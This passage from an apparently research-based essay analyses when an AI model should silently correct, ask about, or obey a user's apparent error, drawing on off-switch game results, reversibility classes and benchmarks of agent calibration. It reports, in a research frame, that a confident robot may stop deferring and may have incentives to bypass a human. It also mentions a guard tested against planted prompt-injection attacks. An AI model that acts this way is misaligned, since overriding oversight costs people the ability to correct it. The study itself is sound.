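Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also look at a human who sometimes decides wrongly, mostly when little is at stake. They assume that the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and obtain

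Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess, and E[π′] measures how strongly her approval rises with the value of the action. As the robot becomes more certain, σ² shrinks, and so does the first term. A robot that is certain and believes the human is unreliable will therefore stop waiting for her, even if waiting has no downside. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. An assistant that overestimates how often its user makes mistakes would treat an adult like that toddler.

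Making the robot doubt itself more than the evidence justifies is not a remedy. In the simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra doubt reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from. This counts in favour of the restriction, which overrides the assistant's confidence only on high-stakes or irreversible matters.

They left the case of a robot with a wrong model of the human to future work, and Milli and colleagues took it up the next year. Milli's team examined a robot that obeys too little because its model omits something, and another that misjudges how error-prone the human is. The theoretically optimal robot weighs the human's orders against its prior beliefs about her values, so if it overestimates how error-prone she is, it gives her orders too little weight.

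A simpler robot, which looks only for the values that would make her orders most probable, does not have this weakness. A wrong error rate scales all its estimates by the same factor, so it still chooses the same action. It also obeys her first order as long as some values in its model could make that order the best one. Milli and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer the simpler method, though it is not optimal in theory.

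The same property can be used to detect when a robot's model is missing something. The robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in the simulations, and checks for each order whether its model, fitted to that order alone, would have recommended the same action. If the model recommends a different action too often, the robot keeps obeying. Robots with this test did better than robots without it when the model was missing something, and just as well when it wasn't.

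An assistant could use a trial period of this kind to discover that it misunderstands a user's calendar habits. The trial would help less with rent payments, because a landlord might change banks only once in ten years, and a model that leaves out this possibility would pass every test before then.

According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Carey reached a similar conclusion about the framework behind the off-switch game. Within that framework, an agent that starts with a wrong view of the human's rationality or values can keep resisting correction. Uncertainty makes the agent defer only if it is uncertain about the right things.

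### When the user's answer is wrong

The formulas so far assume that asking the user reveals the truth. This is reasonable for a slip, since the user knows what she meant to type, but it can fail completely when she holds a false belief. If the assistant asks the owner of the folder whether she wants to delete it, she will say yes because she thinks she has a backup. The question is useful only if the assistant includes what the backup log shows.

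*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when the human and the AI each see only part of the situation, the AI may have an incentive to bypass even a perfectly rational human, because she may stop a good action when she lacks information the AI has. If that information is in a log file, an assistant can at least show her the file.

Users also answer carelessly. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the game to any belief the robot might have and any rate of human error. Applied to a correction, their result is that asking, if it is free, beats correcting when

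(1 − p)rA > p(1 − r)B

where r is the probability that the user decides correctly. (They allow r to differ between good and bad actions.) The left side is the harm that she prevents by rejecting wrong corrections, and the right side is the benefit she loses by rejecting good ones. If A and B are equal, the condition reduces to r > p. The assistant should put the question to her only if she is more likely to be right than it is.

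The insurance argument is considerably weaker if users sometimes answer wrongly. Suppose they do so once in 100 times. Asking about the rent then has an expected loss of 11: 1 for the question and 10 for the wrong answers. If the assistant's 99.95% confidence is accurate, the restriction now raises the expected loss by 10.5 instead of 0.5. If the true figure is 97%, the restriction lowers it by 19 instead of 29. The assistant would have to be overconfident in about 36% of such cases, not 1.7%, for the restriction to reduce expected loss on average. The argument is weaker still for a user who approves everything without reading, because asking her whether she meant the usual account has the same result as correcting it, with an extra click.

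The assistant can avoid part of the loss by still using its own evidence after the user replies. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on assistants that remember a user's preferences, includes a model in which each question carries a fixed penalty and each answer has a fixed probability of being wrong. An assistant that relies on the answer alone is wrong as often as the user. If it combines the answer with what it already knew, it does at least as well and sometimes better. *CAPTURE* presents this as a mathematical result, not as evidence of how accurate people's answers are.

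An assistant can combine the two without overruling the user. If she confirms the unfamiliar account number and the assistant still has strong reason to doubt it, it can ask again and show both numbers with the differing digits marked. If her errors on the two questions were independent, she would get both wrong once in 10,000 times.

### When the insurance is a bad bargain

Even if the user's answers are always right, the restriction leaves her worse off when asking is slow. Suppose the rent is due tonight, she is on a plane, and waiting for her answer would mean a loss of 60 in late fees and trouble with the landlord. If the true probability that the correction is right is 97%, correcting has an expected loss of 30, so the restriction adds 30 to her expected loss. If she cannot answer at all, the assistant can only comply, at an expected loss of 970, or hold off.

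Asking is also not worthwhile when the same question comes up constantly. A business's assistant might suspect a mistake in 2,000 payments a month and be right 99.95% of the time. Asking about each one costs 2,000 units a month and prevents, on average, one wrong correction costing 1,000. Asking is probably even less worthwhile than these figures suggest, because people who answer 2,000 questions a month stop reading them.

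The restriction also does little good where a correction is irreversible but hardly matters, such as changing a restaurant's name in an email to a friend before sending it. Suppose a wrong change has a loss of 3, asking a question has a loss of 1, and the assistant is 95% sure of the correction. Correcting then has an expected loss of only 0.15, but the restriction requires the assistant to ask. Overconfidence is a weak reason to ask, since correcting is still better unless the true probability of being right is below two thirds. The better reason is that the assistant may have misjudged the stakes, for instance if the friend is about to drive across town to the restaurant named in the email.

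Researchers have since looked for ways to vary the amount of asking with its cost. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies how the cost of sending a message changes the best strategies of a human and an AI in that problem. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models people's decisions to ask in terms of expected regret, roughly what someone can expect to lose by acting now instead of finding out first. When there are two possible outcomes, this is Δ.

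Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built this comparison into agents based on large language models. Before asking a question, the agent weighs how much it expects the answer to improve its result against the effort for the user. In a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-set confidence thresholds. Its largest advantage, 1.36 points of utility, came when questions placed a heavy burden on the user. This suggests that fixed limits, including the restriction's, do most harm where asking is most burdensome. But the requests in these tasks had missing details, not mistakes, so the agents never had to decide whether to override something the user had said. The calculation also requires probabilities, and an agent that supplies its own can be as overconfident about the value of a question as about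 the answer.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adds the possibility that the user corrects the assistant after it has acted. If the action is final, the assistant has to ask any question beforehand. If the user can easily correct the action, acting immediately may be better, because the assistant can learn from her correction what it would have learned from her answer. In the calendar case, the assistant enters the lunch on Thursday the 12th, tells the user, and changes it if she objects. She then has to reply only when the assistant is wrong, about one time in 20, provided she reads the message before Thursday.

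## When is a wrong correction cheap, and when can it be undone?

If the assistant moves the lunch to Thursday the 12th and tells the user, she can still move it back. She knows what she typed, she has permission to edit her calendar, and nobody else has seen the entry. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses conditions like these to classify the actions AI agents take through software tools.

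### Five classes of action

Each class describes what recovery from an action would take, and comes with a suggested policy.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state, before any outsider has seen the change | Act, then tell the user |
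| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited and knowable cost, that leads to an acceptable result | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside process, or effort without a known limit | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works, for example because private information has got out or the only copy is gone | Never act without explicit authorization |

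An action is restorable only if it meets three conditions. A full record of the earlier state must exist, such as a version history or a copy made beforehand. The principal, here the person or program whose authority is in question, must already be able to put that state back without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. If an assistant changes a tax form, logs the changes and then submits the form, its action meets only the first condition.

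Waghmare and Sufi classify actions that succeed as requested and leave malfunctions aside. This scope suits the restriction, because a wrong correction is usually an action that worked but that the user did not want.

By these standards, the lunch entry is restorable, while rent sent to the wrong account is hard to recover at best. A fresh backup of the project folder is restorable if only the owner can read the drive. If her colleagues can also read it and have opened the confidential files, deleting the copy does not undo the disclosure.

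Read strictly, the restriction lets an assistant make corrections only in the first two classes. Waghmare and Sufi set nearly the same limit on acting without asking, except that they allow budgets for compensable actions. They do not treat their classes as a measure of harm, because a compensable action may still do serious damage before anyone compensates for it.

Researchers disagree about whether some actions are irreversible. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) use a similar four-class scheme and count a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi call any message meant for outsiders irreversible, even if someone can delete it. A second email mostly repairs the damage if the assistant put the wrong restaurant in the first one, but not if it changed the recipient and sent a medical letter to the wrong Anna, who still knows what the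 letter said.

*POLAR* (2026) describes a system that scores reversibility from 0 to 1 instead. An action with an exact inverse keeps its full weight, while one that the agent can only compensate for loses weight in proportion to the expected loss. Some actions are reversible only within a certain limit, and these keep their full weight until the limit is passed, then score zero. A hotel booking with free cancellation until 6 pm would therefore be fully reversible at 5:59 pm and irreversible at 6:01 pm. An assistant that remembers only that bookings at this hotel are refundable would still treat the booking as reversible after the deadline.

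### What the undo commands restored

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undoing an action restores the earlier state. In one experiment an agent edited a text file, and in some runs a colleague then edited it too. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file worked perfectly when nobody had edited the file after the agent. When the colleague had changed a different paragraph, restoring the copy erased the colleague's work in all four test files.

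Two other methods did better. One restored the copy only if the file had not changed since the agent's edit. The other, a three-way merge, compared the original, the agent's version and the current version. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when they were in separate paragraphs. When both had edited the same line, it made no change.

A database test had a similar result. The agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo command deleted both. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a test that only compared those two states would have shown a perfect recovery. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a test of an undo procedure must also check that later work survives.

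In Git, the program most software developers use to keep versions of their code, the documented undo command usually removed the new version the agent had saved. But when the agent had saved in the middle of merging two lines of work, the undo lost the information that a merge was pending. If a colleague had saved another version after the agent's, the command removed the colleague's version from the top of the history and left the agent's in place.

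In the last experiment, they closed browser tabs that contained unsent drafts. Reopening the tab restored text from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three browsers lost drafts from an editor with formatting and recovered drafts from a page that saved every keystroke locally. The browsers ran under somewhat different conditions, so the experiment does not show that Safari itself caused the difference. It does show that closing a tab can be undone in some cases but not others, so the action can't be assigned to a single class of reversibility.

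Waghmare and Sufi used small invented files in these tests and chose each one to check a particular claim about recovery. The four text files differed only in their characters and line endings. The results therefore show ways an undo can fail, but not how often it fails.

An assistant without a saved copy might try to work out the reverse change itself, but it can make errors that restoring a copy would avoid. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had language models edit a document and then reverse the edit, for example by splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and merging them again. Every edit had an exact inverse, but the models often failed to carry it out. After one edit and reversal, the three best models scored between 94% and 97% on a measure of similarity to the original. Most of the 19 models handled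 Python code almost without loss but did worse on most other kinds of document. These models date from the spring of 2026 or earlier and had no editing tools in the main experiment, so newer systems may do better.

*Parallax* (2026) proposes taking such a copy before any destructive action, and claims that nothing the system itself controls is then truly irreversible. It concedes that this does not cover sent emails or other effects on outside systems, and recommends human approval for those. Waghmare and Sufi let a saved copy lower an action's class only if the system confirms the copy beforehand. In their file tests, when no copy was available, the system treated the edit as irreversible and withheld it.

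Even a working undo feature may cover less than a user expects. According to Anthropic's documentation, its programming agent, Claude Code, saves snapshots of files so that users can rewind its edits. By default, it deletes them about 30 days after a session last saved one. Rewinding also covers only changes made with the agent's file-editing tools, not those made through shell commands. The agent could correct the same line either way, and the user could not tell from the resulting text whether rewinding would undo the correction.

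### Ratings for 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that connect AI agents to other software. They rated 333, or 62%, as having no effect, mostly because these tools only read information. Of the 203 tools that change something, they rated 31 as restorable, 18 as compensable, 39 as hard to recover from and 115 as irreversible. If these ratings are right, the restriction rules out corrections made with about 85% of the tools that change something, unless the assistant can make the action restorable, for instance by saving a copy first.

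Even this may have been optimistic. Sufi rated a selection of the tools again, and 75 of his 148 ratings matched the original ones. Another 67 put the tool in a higher class, where effects are harder to undo, and six put it in a lower one. Of the 31 restorable ratings, he kept only one and changed 15 to compensable, 10 to hard to recover and five to irreversible.

This is weak evidence about which ratings are right. The only reviewer was an author of the paper, and he approved ratings for 139 of the tools in batches after an AI system proposed them. Waghmare and Sufi therefore do not treat the match rate of about 51% as a measure of accuracy. They trace the differences to assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change, who can reverse it, and whether to count possible failures. The answers depend on where and how someone uses a tool, so a calendar tool can be restorable for a user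 whose calendar is private but not for one whose whole office watches it. A list of ratings could replace the assistant's judgment, but it would have to cover such differences.

The makers of these tools can also label them as read-only or destructive. When Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their five classes, the results matched their own ratings for 363 of 481 comparable tools. No tool's labels translated to "compensable", because the labels can't express that class.

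Whether an action counts as reversible can also depend on what the agent did earlier. A web request is usually harmless, but an agent that has just read the user's email could include something from it in the request. Waghmare and Sufi built a guard that, once the agent has read data, treats any tool that can send data out as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. In some of these runs, an attacker had planted instructions. They could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks, and the guard would have paused for confirmation before that action in all 29. A simpler rule that requires confirmation before every change would have done so in 18.

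The guard would have interrupted harmless runs about as often as the simpler rule, with 1,904 questions over 1,209 runs compared with the rule's 1,895. But its whole advantage came from treating visits to web pages as a possible way for data to leak. When Waghmare and Sufi counted those visits as ordinary reading, the guard caught 18, the same number as the simpler rule.

### Someone has to notice

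Someone also has to notice a wrong correction before it can be undone. When a user types "SEPT1" or "MARCH1" into a spreadsheet, the program usually converts the entry to a date. That is what most people want, but these are also names of human genes. In *Gene name errors*, Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021) searched the supplementary files of genomics articles published from 2014 to 2020. Of the 11,117 articles that had gene lists in Excel files, 3,436 (30.9%) contained at least one such error. The share had not fallen after a well-publicized warning in 2016.

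Each change was trivial and easy to reverse when it happened. But the program didn't report it, and the wrong entries could remain among thousands of correct ones until the authors published the file. Some researchers think these errors have little effect on an article's conclusions, while Abeysooriya and colleagues see them as a symptom of relying too much on spreadsheets. Their sample covered only open-access articles, but it shows that experts can overlook a silent correction for years, even in their own data.

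Some of the original gene names can no longer be recovered from the files. *Gene Updater* describes a program that turns the dates back into gene names. Of the 81 files with gene names that journals published in June 2022, 28 contained date errors. The program repaired about 79% of the affected files. It failed on files that had the entries "Mar-01" or "Mar-02" and no other description of the gene, because different names can turn into the same date. MARC1 and MARCH1, for example, both become "Mar-01". If an assistant's correction can likewise turn two different requests into the same one, nobody can tell from the result which request the user made, so the assistant has to keep the user's original words.

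How much a wrong correction costs therefore depends on how likely the user is to notice it. Suppose that putting the lunch back on the right day costs her 1 unit, the nuisance of answering a short question, and that going on the wrong day costs 5. If she notices a wrong correction three times out of four, the average loss is

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2

which is the loss assumed for the lunch in the earlier calculations. If the assistant says nothing and she never notices, the loss is 5.

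Notices also burden the user, who has to read them even when the assistant is right. If the assistant is 95% confident and that confidence is justified, the expected loss is 0.25 for a silent correction and 0.1 for a correction with a notice. The notice is then worth giving only if the burden of reading it is less than 0.15, or about a seventh of the burden of a question. A grey line under the calendar entry probably qualifies, unlike an alert that makes her phone ring. If the assistant is right only 80% of the time, the notice is worth giving as long as that burden is less than 0.6. Notices also help people discover how often the assistant is wrong, which they could hardly do if it corrected everything silently.

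### Notices, undo windows and previews

Designers can give the user a chance to object at different moments.

| Design | When the user can object | What happens if she does nothing | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | After the change has taken effect | The correction stands | She reads the notice too late |
| Undo window | Until a set time | The correction becomes final | She is away when the window closes |
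| Preview | Before anything happens | Usually nothing, until she approves | She has to look at every correction, right or wrong |

A program can offer an undo window by making a change at once and keeping the old version for a while, as a trash folder does with deleted files. It can also delay the change, as some email programs do by holding a message for a few seconds after the user presses "send". Only the delay prevents outsiders from seeing a wrong correction.

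A delay can therefore make an irreversible correction restorable. If the assistant changes a restaurant's name in an email, tells the user and holds the message for an hour, she can restore her wording before it is sent. The restriction would then seem to allow the correction if she is likely to see the notice in time. The delay doesn't help if she is asleep, a weakness that DWIM's cautious mode shared.

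The right length also depends on the mistake. A few seconds may be enough for a slip in the user's own wording, since she often sees it as soon as she presses the button. She needs longer if she has to look something up to judge the correction, such as whether the landlord has really changed banks.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends listing everything the agent has done, with an undo button next to each reversible action. If an action can't be undone, the program should tell the user and offer the best alternative, such as a follow-up email. The guide also describes a preview in which the agent simulates its plan and shows the user what would change before she approves it.

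When an assistant shows a preview and waits for approval, it is still asking the user a question. For a single lunch, the preview saves her no effort compared with asking directly. It is more useful when the assistant proposes correcting 300 file names at once, because she can look over one list instead of answering 300 questions. But a preview protects her only if it correctly predicts the real effects. A preview of the Git command, for instance, would have had to include the pending merge.

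Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it work without approving individual steps in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to prefer to watch and step in rather than approve everything beforehand, which favours notices and undo windows over previews. However, these users had often chosen to watch an agent write code, and people whose assistant sorts their mail in the background may notice much less.

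### When the objection comes late

An assistant often keeps working after a correction. After moving the lunch to the 12th, it might reserve a table and buy a train ticket for that day. A user who objects immediately has only one entry to change, but one who objects that evening may also have to cancel the reservation and pay a fee to exchange the ticket.

Zhai and colleagues study what happens when a user changes her instructions while an agent is working. Objecting to a wrong correction has much the same effect as changing the instructions. If the agent has only read information, there is nothing to undo. It can reverse some other steps exactly, usually with little extra work. If it can only compensate for a step, some loss is unavoidable, and if a step was irreversible, it can no longer fully do what the user wants. This follows directly from their definitions, but it matters in practice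 because a more capable model cannot remove these losses once the agent has acted, whereas designers can reduce them by giving tools a cancel function or by putting irreversible steps last.

They also define a reversibility ratio for a task:

number of available tools that are read-only or exactly reversible / number of all available tools

For example, an assistant with twelve tools, nine of which only read or make reversible changes, has a ratio of 0.75. Because the ratio is known before the task starts, it is useful for deciding how freely an assistant may correct. But it doesn't measure what share of the assistant's steps can be undone. An assistant with nine tools for reading and one for sending emails has a ratio of 0.9 and could still send 40 emails.

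Zhai and colleagues also claim that a run of n steps contains, on average, at least (1 − ratio) × n steps with unavoidable costs. This follows only if the agent uses its irreversible and compensable tools at least as often as the others, and it probably uses them much less. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls were irreversible, whereas Waghmare and Sufi classified 21% of their tools as irreversible. The two figures use different definitions, and Anthropic had Claude classify each call in isolation, but agents clearly read and edit far more than they send or delete. Even at 0.8%, a task with 125 calls would include one irreversible call on average.

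Zhai and colleagues gave agents tasks such as planning an event or a trip and changed the instructions partway through. One method went back to the first step that conflicted with the new instructions and redid the work from there. It discarded an average of 0.78 steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again, and the results were about as good (3.07 and 3.17 on a scale from 1 to 5). When all the tools were read-only or reversible, this method scored 0.19 below an agent that had known the final instructions from the beginning. When some tools were neither, it scored between 0.44 and 0.77 below, although the gap did not widen steadily as the share of read-only or reversible tools fell.

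They also varied the timing, using a scripted program in place of a real language model. The method discarded nothing when the change came before any compensable or irreversible step. When the change came after all of them, the method discarded about two steps, compared with nearly eight for starting again. The experiments used only simulated tools, so they show how wasted work depends on timing but provide little evidence of what cancelling a real booking costs.

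### Cheap for whom?

Whether a wrong correction can be undone depends at least partly on the software. How much harm it does depends on the person affected and her circumstances, and the assistant may know little about either.

Suppose a user who has bought cow's milk every week for two years orders soy milk. The assistant assumes this is a mistake and orders cow's milk. In most weeks the wrong carton would be a small annoyance, but this week her nephew, who is allergic to cow's milk, is staying with her. The shop will refund the carton, but that won't undo an allergic reaction if he drinks the milk.

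A deadline can also limit how long a correction can be safely undone. Another user tells his assistant to save a spreadsheet as "Reciepts", and the assistant corrects the spelling. His accountant's software collects the file at midnight, but it looks for the misspelled name because of an old typo that nobody fixed. The user can reverse the correction without harm by renaming the file before midnight, but after that he may have missed a tax deadline.

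A wrong correction may also harm someone other than the user. If an assistant moves a plumber's visit from Tuesday to Thursday because it thinks the user confused the days, she may not mind, since she is home on both, but the plumber may have turned down another job on Tuesday. An assistant that counts only its user's losses would consider this correction low-stakes. The same sum also matters more to some users than to others. A $30 late fee is a nuisance to most people, but for someone with $20 in the bank it can lead to an overdraft and further fees.

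Rare facts of this kind can account for most of the expected loss. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 wrong milk orders have a loss of 2 and the remaining one has a loss of 10,000. The average loss is then about 12, six times the typical loss. If asking the user has a loss of 1, the assistant should be at least 92% sure before correcting, whereas 50% would be enough if every wrong order had a loss of 2. An assistant that judges the stakes by what usually happens will therefore correct when it isn't sure enough, even if it is right about the loss from nearly every order.

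Looking at all past milk orders would not show how harmful a wrong correction is likely to be. What matters is the harm done when the user meant what she typed, and people who order something unusual on purpose tend to have a reason. Most wrong cartons of milk are harmless, but one that replaces a deliberate order for soy milk is more likely to reach someone who cannot drink it. An out-of-character order is therefore evidence of a mistake, but also a sign that a wrong correction could be harmful.

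### A million small corrections

A loss that is trivial to one person can become large when an assistant serves many people. Suppose an assistant makes a million corrections a day, 1% of them are wrong, and each wrong one has a loss of 2 units:

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 2 = 20,000 units a day

This alone is no argument against correcting, because the benefits add up too. Asking every time would mean a loss of a million units a day. If obeying a mistake has a loss of 5, as in the lunch example, complying every time would mean a loss of 4.95 million. By this measure, correcting does much better, with a loss of 20,000 units.

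However, the total doesn't show how the losses are distributed. If 10,000 different people each have to change a calendar entry, little harm is done. But the same people may be harmed repeatedly. An assistant that changes unusual surnames to more common ones may misspell Smyth every day, while rarely affecting anyone named Smith. Many errors may also happen at once. If a bank introduces a new format for account numbers, the assistant could mistake them all for typing errors and make the same wrong correction for every customer in the same week.

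Errors can also accumulate in one place. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, documents edited by the three best models lost an average of 25% of their content over 20 edits, or about 1.4% per edit if the loss was even. A user who checked after one edit might have found the damage acceptable or missed it. The models made these errors while carrying out instructions, not while correcting users' mistakes, but an assistant that keeps adjusting the same report or address book could do similar damage.

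In *Low Stakes Alignment*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines the stakes as low when no handful of decisions matters much by itself. Only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. If it behaves badly for a while, they can then retrain it before anything irreversibly bad happens.

In the formal version, the system makes T decisions. No single decision can change the total value of the outcome by more than ρ, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before training on new data takes effect. The goal is to come within

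O(ρk√T)

of the value an aligned system would achieve, which means that the shortfall may grow at most in proportion to ρk√T. If the system makes four times as many decisions, the permitted shortfall only doubles, so the shortfall per decision halves. The product ρk is the most damage the system can do before retraining changes its behaviour, and it has to be small compared with everything at stake.

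With a million corrections a day and a month between rounds of training, k is 30 million. If each wrong correction can cause a loss of at most 2 units, ρk is 60 million units, the maximum loss for a month in which every correction was wrong. At an error rate of 1%, the loss would be at most 600,000 units.

Christiano assumed that the stakes were low so that researchers could work on one part of the alignment problem separately. An assistant that follows the restriction has to determine whether the stakes are low for each request, and it would misjudge the milk order. His definition also leaves out who bears the losses. Retraining the assistant in November may spare other users, but the plumber will still have lost his Tuesday.

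Retraining also requires data on which corrections were wrong. In his argument, Christiano assumes that developers can measure exactly how good each decision was, though he does not expect this in practice. Silent corrections fall far short of this, because users don't report errors they don't notice. He also warns that low-stakes decisions can add up to a disaster if things get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people do not understand. The gene names are a mild example, since the problem continued for years even though researchers understood it well.

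### Cheap but final, reversible but costly

Some wrong corrections can do serious harm even though they are reversible. Suppose a user enters an expected bonus of 40,000 in her household budget, and the assistant changes it to 4,000 because last year's bonus was 4,200. The file is private, the program keeps every earlier version, and she can restore the old figure with one click. The correction meets all three of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for exact restoration. But if she sees the new total, decides she cannot afford a house and withdraws her offer, restoring the file will not reinstate the offer. Her withdrawal does not violate the third condition, which concerns only outsiders who act on the changed state.

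Other wrong corrections do little harm but can't be reversed. Suppose a user searches the web for a film with an oddly spelled title, and the assistant changes the title to the normal spelling. An outside company has received the query, and nobody can take it back. The user loses only the few seconds it takes to search again.

Requiring a correction to be both low-stakes and reversible gives the user a second chance when the assistant misjudges one of the two. With only the low-stakes requirement, everything would depend on the assistant's estimate of the loss, and it would have ordered the cow's milk because a mistake there seems to do little harm. But a shop has received the order and may already have packed it, so the assistant should ask under the reversibility requirement. Reversibility alone would let the assistant change the budget. To see that the change isn't low-stakes, the assistant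 has to realize that people make large decisions based on such figures.

Read literally, a restriction that requires corrections to be both low-stakes and reversible also forbids the assistant to fix the spelling of a film title in a web search. A sensible version would need an exception for losses this small, and the assistant would again have to recognize when the exception applies. The two requirements also don't catch every harmful correction. An assistant that corrects "Reciepts" at three in the afternoon has every reason to think that the change is low-stakes and reversible, but that stops being true at midnight.

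## How well do AI systems judge their own confidence, the stakes and reversibility?

Language models have mostly done badly in tests of how well they judge their own confidence, the stakes and reversibility. Few of these tests involved a user's mistake.

### Noticing that something is wrong

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and hold back from the other. The two tasks differ in a single detail, such as a missing name, a broken tool or a contradiction. The agent gets credit for holding back only if it refuses or asks the user before taking the action in question. It gets no credit for stopping silently.

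The main measure is paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which the agent handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignored the content and acted at random with probability a would get a pair right with probability a(1 − a), which is at most 25%.

The average paired accuracy was 45.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%, but they made different errors. Gemini carried out 90.5% of the tasks it should have and held back from 65.4% of the others, while Opus carried out 76.5% and held back from 79.0%. Multiplying Gemini's two rates gives about 59%, the paired accuracy we would expect if its success on one task in a pair were unrelated to its success on the other. Across all the models, the correlation between carrying out the right tasks and holding back from the others was slightly negative.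 A model's skill at a task is therefore almost no help in predicting whether it will notice when it shouldn't do it.

Two of the eight categories resemble suspected mistakes. In one, the request is self-contradictory, as when a user says he is going to Paris on 20 April and asks for a flight that leaves Paris that day. In the other, the evidence conflicts, as when the user says a meeting is at 2 pm but the calendar shows 3 pm, or when two tools return conflicting results. These were the two hardest categories, with average paired accuracies of 33% and 28%. Opus 4.7 scored highest in both, with 68.6% on self-contradictory requests and 40.0% on conflicting evidence.

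Most of the agents' errors were acting when they should have held back. They held back on only 41% of self-contradictory requests, while they carried out 90% of the matching consistent requests. They needlessly held back on at most the remaining 10%, since some of those failures were probably botched tasks.

Because mistakes are rare in ordinary use, a false alarm rate of 10% could make most of an assistant's suspicions wrong. Suppose one request in 100 contradicts itself and an assistant performs as these agents did. Out of 1,000 requests, it would catch about 4 of the 10 contradictions and could raise up to 99 false alarms on the other 990. With 99 false alarms, only about 4% of its suspicions would be right. If it raised false alarms on just 1% of the consistent requests, about 29% would be right. Under the losses assumed earlier for the lunch, the assistant should comply when a suspicion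 has a 4% chance of being right, ask at 29%, and correct only above 50%.

Agents can miss a contradiction even after receiving the evidence for it. In the categories where the problem appears only once work has begun, 74% of the agents that went ahead when they should have held back had already received a tool result showing the problem. *Knowing but Not Correcting* reports the same pattern for factual errors in routine tasks.

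The scores do not measure how well an assistant would correct mistakes, because Liu and colleagues count every correction as a failure. If an agent trusts the calendar, books a room for 3 pm and tells the user, it fails the task, although the restriction might allow the correction. Small differences in the scores also call for caution. Each model tried each task once, which leaves a margin of about 5.5 points either way, and GPT-5.4 helped to generate the tasks, judged the answers and was one of the models tested. However, human annotators rated 94% to 98% of a sample of the pairs as well designed, and judges from other model families largely agreed with GPT-5.4.

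### Confidence

An assistant that suspects a mistake must also judge how likely it is to be right. Most earlier research on calibration concerned single answers to questions, but several studies from 2026 examine agents that carry out longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the probability of success before, during and after each attempt.

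| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Average estimate after the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Ranking score before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Ranking score after the attempt | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The ranking score is the probability that a successful attempt received a higher estimate than a failed one, so guessing would score 0.5.

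The models were usually overconfident. Across all the methods of asking, 62% of the confidence estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, whereas only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%. Claude's confidence fell during 97% of its attempts and ended up below its real success rate, but it fell on successful attempts as well as failed ones, so the drop was not much use for telling them apart.

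The ranking scores are more worrying for the restriction than the overconfidence. A standard statistical adjustment reduced the average gap between GPT's stated confidence and its success rate from 42 points to one. But this adjustment keeps the estimates in the same order, so it doesn't make them better at separating successes from failures. A model that solves 35% of its tasks would be perfectly calibrated if it gave 35% as its confidence every time. Those estimates wouldn't show which tasks it got wrong, so an assistant couldn't use them to pick out the requests it should correct.

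Seeing a finished solution may even make a model's judgment worse. On one task, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the solution depended on the exact name of a browser setting that it could not look up. The reviewing agent estimated 82% after reading a plausible solution, which then failed. All three models had better ranking scores before the attempt than after it, although the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. An assistant that has already drafted the corrected request might be overconfident for the same reason, so it may be better to ask for its confidence before it drafts anything.

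Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs helped somewhat. The share of failed attempts that received high confidence dropped from 72% to 45%, and Claude's ranking score after the attempt rose from 0.55 to 0.64. GPT just became less confident about everything. The method also cost more than twice as much per task. An assistant could do something similar by looking for reasons the user might have meant exactly what she typed.

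Training can also make an AI system's confidence more accurate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training an agent on household tasks in a text-based simulation, with rewards for confidence that matched the task's eventual outcome. The average calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent solved as many tasks as before. It could recognize from the first step which tasks it was going to fail, but it was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. An assistant trained this way might learn that it often misjudges account numbers, but still not recognize when the landlord really has changed banks.

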